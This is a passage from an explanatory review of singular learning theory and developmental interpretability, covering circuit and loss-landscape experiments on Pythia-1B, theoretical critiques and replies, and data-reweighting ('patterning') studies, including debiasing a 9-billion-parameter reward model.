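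They identified the circuit with ablation, path patching and other standard methods, without landscape measurements. It has 26 components, which encode the current token, update the stack, look up which bracket must close, select the matching symbol and adjust the final prediction. To test the circuit, they deleted the directions that carry the stack from the outputs of eight early components. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

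They then measured the loss landscape around each component, moving its weights so little that the model's predictions hardly changed. Their main measure was the Fisher trace, the total curvature over the component's parameters. In the formula for a single parameter, the estimate is proportional to curvature when nβμ is small compared with γ. When nβ is large, it approaches a count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC itself. To compare these measurements with each component's causal effect, they set its output to zero and measured how far the predictions moved.

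In the finished model, an LLC estimate ranked the 144 components similarly to ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was slightly negative. The natural-text sample had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 for the first correlation, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text.

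The result also depended on how they scaled the changes to the weights. They had made each change proportional to the typical size of the weights being changed. When they instead used one small absolute size for all weights, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. A component's exact LLC is the same under either scaling, so estimates of this kind must reflect something besides the LLC.

The comparison over training tests Hoogland's second claim more directly. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's Fisher trace tracked changes in its ablation effect, with a median correlation of 0.51 after allowing for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation effect with the median effect across all components, the correlation was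 still 0.50. The correlation was also not much higher for components in the circuit (0.56) than for those outside it (0.49). Curvature therefore indicated fairly well when the model was changing, but poorly which components were responsible.

Another measure did much better, with a correlation of 0.97 that was specific to each component. It records how the predictions change when a component's output becomes slightly stronger or weaker. That is close to a very small ablation, so it should predict the effect of a full one. It doesn't need SLT. Once the researchers accounted for this measure, the Fisher trace added almost nothing.

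The count of constrained directions was the measure closest to the LLC. Its changes had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. A component's ablation effect can change while the count stays the same. Suppose a model's output is s × θ, with θ as its only parameter. The data constrain one direction and the LLC is ½ whether s is small or large, but removing θ has a much larger effect when s is large. Ji and colleagues conclude that established circuit components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrained.

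This is a problem in principle for the claim that the LLC and circuit analysis identify the same structure, because a component's complexity is not the same as its importance. The LLC might still show when a component first takes on a role, but one shouldn't expect it to track the component's influence afterwards.

### The usual sampler at a billion parameters

Ji and colleagues designed their measurements to stay local because the usual sampler, SGLD, did not. They ran it with the standard settings of Timaeus's software on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints, twice each. The typical weight moved by about three or seven times its own size, depending on the step size. All 48 runs ended at weights where the model's predictions were no longer intact.

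With the smaller step size, the push towards lower loss effectively trained the model on the test batch. The average loss fell below its starting value, and the estimated LLC was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, although a true LLC cannot be negative. A pull strong enough to keep the sampler close completely outweighed the loss, so the samples no longer reflected the landscape.

The team did not get a definite number by computing the curvatures directly, without the sampler, either. They found no gap between constrained and free directions, and the count kept growing as they increased nβ.

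These tests mean that a smooth LLC curve from a large model alone does not show that the sampler measured the landscape near the trained weights. They do not show that the earlier estimates on 3-million-parameter models were wrong. Hoogland and colleagues reported stable estimates when the pull was strong enough, and Wang and colleagues checked theirs against ablations. A sampler that strays from the trained weights can still detect something real, since estimates from far-ranging runs followed the gradual formation of one internal variable, the distance back to the last unmatched bracket, and none of the local measures did.

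### The four ways to fail

The bracket experiment gives some support to the worry that transitions are too infrequent. Pythia-1B learned the skill gradually and only in part, reaching an accuracy of 59.5%. One ingredient, a representation of the distance to the last unmatched bracket, formed early. A simple readout of the second layer explained 3% of the variation in this distance at the start of training, 56% by step 2,000 and 68% at the end, step 143,000. Transitions may therefore account for some parts of a skill but not the whole. Even in the small models, Hoogland and colleagues expected only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages.

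The same experiment also raises the opposite worry, that something is nearly always changing. On a version of the task with two bracket types, one head in the eighth layer mattered most at step 1,000, another was prominent by step 3,000, and a third was still contributing at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two improved the model's preference for the correct bracket. The number of components needed to recover most of that preference fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at the end. Studying only the finished model would have missed these changes, which supports Hoogland's case for looking at training. But the changes include no obvious transition that could be used to organise an account of them.

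Whether transitions are too large to trace to a few weights depends on the model. Wang and colleagues localised changes in two layers of heads. In Pythia-1B, however, the Fisher traces of different components rose and fell almost together. Ji and colleagues mixed weights from different checkpoints and traced a late rise in these values mainly to changes in the layers that feed into each component. Changes in the component's own weights alone would have lowered its value. A change in the landscape around a component can therefore originate elsewhere in the network.

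The eight heads in the first layer show why separate findings are hard to combine. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80 units, from about 3.55, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. The sum of their Fisher traces followed the one-at-a-time effects and was unrelated to the joint effect. Ji and colleagues also measured how pairs of components interact in the landscape. These measurements correlated only weakly with the interactions found by joint ablation, at about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs. Circuit researchers who ablate one component at a time would also overlook this group of heads.

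## Skeptics of singular learning theory and the replies to them

The bracket experiment raised doubts about what landscape measurements detect. Other critics question the theory behind those measurements, arguing that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, that it describes an idealised learner with unrealistic amounts of data, or that nobody has shown it to be useful. Most of these critics admire parts of the theory, and its defenders have conceded a good deal to them.

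### Why neural networks generalise

A network with 500,000 parameters can learn to label 50,000 images of handwritten digits correctly and still label new images at random. Researchers can produce such networks by adding images with random labels to the training data. But ordinary training usually finds a network that labels new images well, so some inductive bias must favour certain functions over others that fit the training data equally well.

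"Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick", Hoogland's introduction to SLT, equated complex singularities with fewer effective parameters, fewer effective parameters with simpler functions, and simpler functions with better generalisation. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse disputed the step from fewer effective parameters to simpler functions. A Bayesian learner's bias depends on its prior and on its parameter-function map, the rule that turns a parameter setting into a function. According to Skalse, SLT abstracts away from both.

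Skalse's example was a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The training data consist of one point, y = 1 at x = 1, which both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more parameter changes leave it unchanged, and that learning would therefore favor a needlessly complicated function.

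The calculation doesn't support this. With one data point, the loss doesn't distinguish between the functions, and the LLC is ½ for all of them. With enough data to determine the function, the loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the polynomial's five coefficients. Each of these depends on its own parameters, so their contributions to the LLC add. A product that has to equal 1 contributes ½, and so does a product that has to equal 0, since only one factor needs to be zero. The constant function and x⁴ therefore both have an LLC of 5/2. They differ only in the logarithmic factor in the volume law, which gives the constant function the larger volume.

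A different model provides the example Skalse wanted, in which the more complicated function has the lower LLC. Let f(x) = (1 − u³)x⁴, with u as the only parameter. The model gives the zero function at u = 1, where the loss rises like (u − 1)² and the LLC is ½. It gives x⁴ at u = 0, where the loss rises like u⁶ and the LLC is 1/6.

Murfet was not sure that Skalse's example worked but granted that some such model must exist. He replied that the LLC measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter setting within a given model, and was never meant as an absolute measure of a function's complexity. One can build a model in which the simple function is hard to refine.

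Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the learning coefficient does depend on the prior and the parameter-function map, as well as on the data distribution. Skalse's own example relies on this, since it uses a complicated map to produce its result. Foré also pointed to Watanabe's theorem that a Bayesian learner's expected error, beyond what is unavoidable, is about the learning coefficient divided by the number of samples. With 10,000 samples, a coefficient of 10 gives an excess error of 0.001 nats and a coefficient of 50 gives 0.005. SLT therefore predicts how well a model will generalise once its coefficient is known, but doesn't explain why a neural network trained on photographs or text should have a low one.

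Murfet split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all. He thought SLT came close to answering this, provided that its large-sample results apply in practice and that SGD is close enough to Bayesian learning. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about, and he said SLT was far from answering it. Skalse replied that this second gap was exactly the criticism, and added that the first question isn't very mysterious to a Bayesian.

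Murfet also conceded that he had met people who believed SLT had answered the second question, and that Skalse's complaint about the introductory posts was fair. Skalse accepted that the polynomial example was artificial and that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks. Skalse also agreed that SLT non-trivially reduces the second question to the narrower question of why networks trained on natural data have low values of the loss, the LLC and one other geometric quantity.

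Skalse's own explanation of generalisation has a similar gap. It holds that a neural network's parameter-function map assigns exponentially more parameter settings to simple functions, and SGD behaves roughly like picking at random among the settings that fit the data. One commenter replied that the mathematical argument for this bias only limits how much of the parameter space complex functions can occupy. The limit applies to any simple map, including those of polynomial models that generalise badly, so it isn't specific to neural networks.

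Skalse expected SLT to be more useful for studying sudden changes in training, such as grokking, which are hard to study through the parameter-function map. Murfet likewise said he saw the theory's present value in explaining phase transitions and emergent structure. The objection therefore does little to weaken Hoogland's original programme of detecting structure as it forms. It matters more for the later plan to control generalisation by choosing data, because that plan needs some account of which solutions training prefers.

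### The wrong learner and the wrong limit

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, reviewed *Towards Developmental Interpretability* and called its programme one of the most interesting in the field because it tries to understand deep learning directly and combines theory with experiment. Kosoy thought SLT lacked two pieces. The first is an account of what makes neural network architectures special among singular models, which is close to Murfet's second question. The second is an account of how SGD relates to Bayesian inference. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so no practical training method can perform it. Kosoy suggested extending the theory to a tractable algorithm and looking for a geometric quantity that determines how long the algorithm takes to converge, just as the learning coefficient determines how many samples a learner needs. Kosoy wrote that with both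 pieces, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning.

Kosoy also doubted that phase transitions should be central and would have focused on generalisation instead, because people need to know under what conditions an alignment method will keep working. But Murfet and Skalse had agreed that SLT was strongest on transitions and weakest on why networks generalise, so Kosoy's emphasis would rest on the less developed part of the theory.

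Skalse considers the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning minor, because SGD tends to find the functions that random sampling would. Murfet said he probably saw it as a bigger problem than Skalse did. Another commenter pointed out that networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) sometimes memorise the answers even though they could learn a general rule. The commenter argued that one can't explain this without distinguishing SGD from Bayesian sampling. Skalse answered that the posterior gives memorisation some probability too, so one should ask whether it happens more often than the posterior predicts. The polygon network is a clearer case of the gap, since SGD never made the switch that its posterior did.

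Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, sets SGD aside and argues that SLT can fail even for a perfect Bayesian learner. Vaintrob accepts that the theorems' predictions hold for a fixed network and enough data. But for a network with many parameters, the number of samples needed may in the worst case be exponential in the parameter count, so Vaintrob calls it "true but boring" to say that SLT is mathematically correct.

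The theorems also require the flat directions to be exactly flat. The loss (u + v)² from the earlier example has a line of minima and a coefficient of ½. Adding a millionth of (u − v)² makes the line slope very slightly and raises the coefficient to 1. With far fewer than a million samples, though, the slope barely affects the posterior, which behaves as if the coefficient were still ½. An estimate of ½ would then describe the learner well, even though the exact theorem gives 1.

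This works because there is a large gap between the steep direction and the nearly flat one. Suppose instead that the curvature of the loss is 1 in the first direction, 1/4 in the second, 1/9 in the third and so on. With 10,000 samples, the data constrain about 100 directions and the effective coefficient is around 50, while with a million samples these rise to about 1,000 and 500. There is no stable number to estimate until the data constrain every parameter. Ji and colleagues later ran into this problem when they counted constrained directions in Pythia-1B.

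Vaintrob gave two examples in which the approximation fails. One is a linear network that learns to write a matrix as a product of two smaller ones. SLT gives an exact prediction if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components) are zero. In the weight matrices of real networks, most singular values decline gradually, following a power law. Treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong free energy and the wrong rate at which it grows with the data. The other example is modular addition, where a theory built for networks with many neurons predicts the learner's behaviour accurately. In that theory, the free energy is determined by each neuron's weights behaving like a random draw from a fixed distribution, not by a singular point.

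Murfet had addressed the large-sample assumption in his replies to Skalse. He said that experiments would have to determine whether it holds, and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at low n in the polygon network. He left open whether the formula would also work for large language models. The polygon network is far too small to resolve Vaintrob's worry about what happens as the number of parameters grows.

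Vaintrob nevertheless praised Timaeus's experiments, including its work on susceptibilities and attention heads. The experiments use quantities such as free energy and susceptibility, which are well defined for any Bayesian learner, whether or not singularities explain their values. Vaintrob would describe the results as thermodynamics applied to machine learning. If that is right, the measurements could remain useful even if SLT describes large networks poorly.

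### Correct predictions and useful ones

*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) explained the theory to newcomers, and the comments became a debate about its value. One critic granted that experiments on small transformers had confirmed non-trivial predictions but saw no sign that the predictions were useful, since anyone who wants to know when a model acquires an ability can test it at different checkpoints. The critic also suspected that transitions happen everywhere all the time during the interesting part of training. The founding post had raised the same worry, that transitions might be "too frequent".

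Murfet answered that the early experiments were meant to validate a measuring instrument, so the researchers chose cases they could check by other means. He also pointed out that he had predicted the stages with a falling LLC in mid-2023, before his team found them. Other signals, such as the size of certain normalisation weights, might have revealed the same changes, but he asked how anyone would have known to watch those among the thousands available.

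Like Hoogland, he argued that alignment depends on how models generalise, but he admitted that "the pudding has yet to arrive". He asked what would change the critic's mind, and the critic said it would be a large update if SLT made researchers notably better at predicting a model's downstream behaviour, even in a limited set of cases.

### Choosing data to select an algorithm

The 2026 work on patterning is the best test of that standard so far. Susceptibilities predict how a small change in the training data will shift some property of the model:

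change in properties ≈ susceptibilities × change in data

Wang and Murfet solve this equation in reverse to find the smallest reweighting of the data that should produce a chosen change in the model.

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, which were mostly ones that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. They then trained four models at each of four weightings, counting these tokens zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. Induction heads hardly formed at zero. They formed earlier at two and four, and models trained at four often had three of them, compared with one or occasionally two in ordinary training. This confirms that the method works, but someone who already understood induction heads could have picked similar tokens by hand.

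Their second experiment is harder to explain away. Small transformers learned to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but aren't correctly nested, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting. The left-out strings show which rule a model has learned, because only a model that counts would accept them.

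Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. They generated more strings of each kind, added them to the data and trained 100 new models on each version. Both solutions classify the added strings identically, so the labels did not favor either one.

| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on left-out strings |
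|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | favour counting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | favour nesting | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" strings also moved the models in the intended direction, but they were supposed to do so by raising the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC fell for both solutions, and it fell further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the added data changed the distribution too much for an equation that assumes small changes.

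This comes close to what the critic asked for, on a toy problem. Landscape measurements correctly predicted how a change in the data would alter behaviour on inputs that the training data never covered. The results also somewhat support the assumption, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis, that SGD tends to find the solutions the posterior favours. However, Wang and Murfet already had examples of both kinds of model and a test that told them apart, and a developer worried about a deceptive model may have neither.

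### Debiasing a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, moved from toy problems to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers and train it on those scores. All three work at Resolution, an organisation whose founding team combined Hoogland, Murfet and others from Timaeus with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team.

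Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers because people often preferred them in the training data. The RM-Bench benchmark measures this bias by having the model choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in the Easy comparisons, both answers have the same style in Normal, and the incorrect answer is longer or more formatted in Hard.

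Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs of answers. They estimated how each pair affected the model's loss on the three kinds of comparison, then solved for weights that would make it do better on Hard and worse on Easy. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for these pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then retrained the model on the reweighted data. A second version used 15 separate losses, one for each kind of comparison in each of five subject areas. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over five training runs:

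| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The first version made the model much less dependent on style but no more accurate overall, because it lost about as much accuracy on Easy as it gained on Hard. The second improved overall accuracy slightly but did worse on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. A simpler scheme that weighted pairs only by length did far worse than patterning, so the susceptibilities contained more information than length alone.

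The first version also had a serious side effect. Accuracy in the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless requests that a model should answer. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. When the researchers reset the weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard remained. They had used the method to find a specific, testable explanation of a failure in a large model.

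SteerRM, a competing method from mechanistic interpretability, uses sparse autoencoders to find features for formatting and suppresses them while the model runs. It gained up to 13.2 points on Hard with a different reward model, compared with patterning's 14.2. SteerRM needs no retraining, whereas computing the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 hours on high-end B200 graphics processors. However, patterning's weights can be reused without new measurements. The three-loss weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model, which has a different architecture.

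By the critic's standard, this is better evidence of usefulness than of prediction. Wang and colleagues chose the target and the strength of the reweighting by trying several settings and checking the results, including those on RewardBench 2. The changes were also far too large for the linear equation to predict their size. Wang and colleagues say that the theory gives the direction of the change, and that only experiment shows the direction is still useful at that strength.

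The result also doesn't depend much on singularities. The calculation doesn't use the LLC, and the equation behind it holds for Bayesian models generally. Wang and colleagues describe their susceptibilities as a Bayesian form of influence functions, an older tool for estimating how individual training examples affect a model. Other researchers had already used influence functions to prune data for reward models. Wang and colleagues targeted benchmark losses rather than circuits or other internal components, so the study shows that they could change the model's behaviour, but not which internal mechanism changed.
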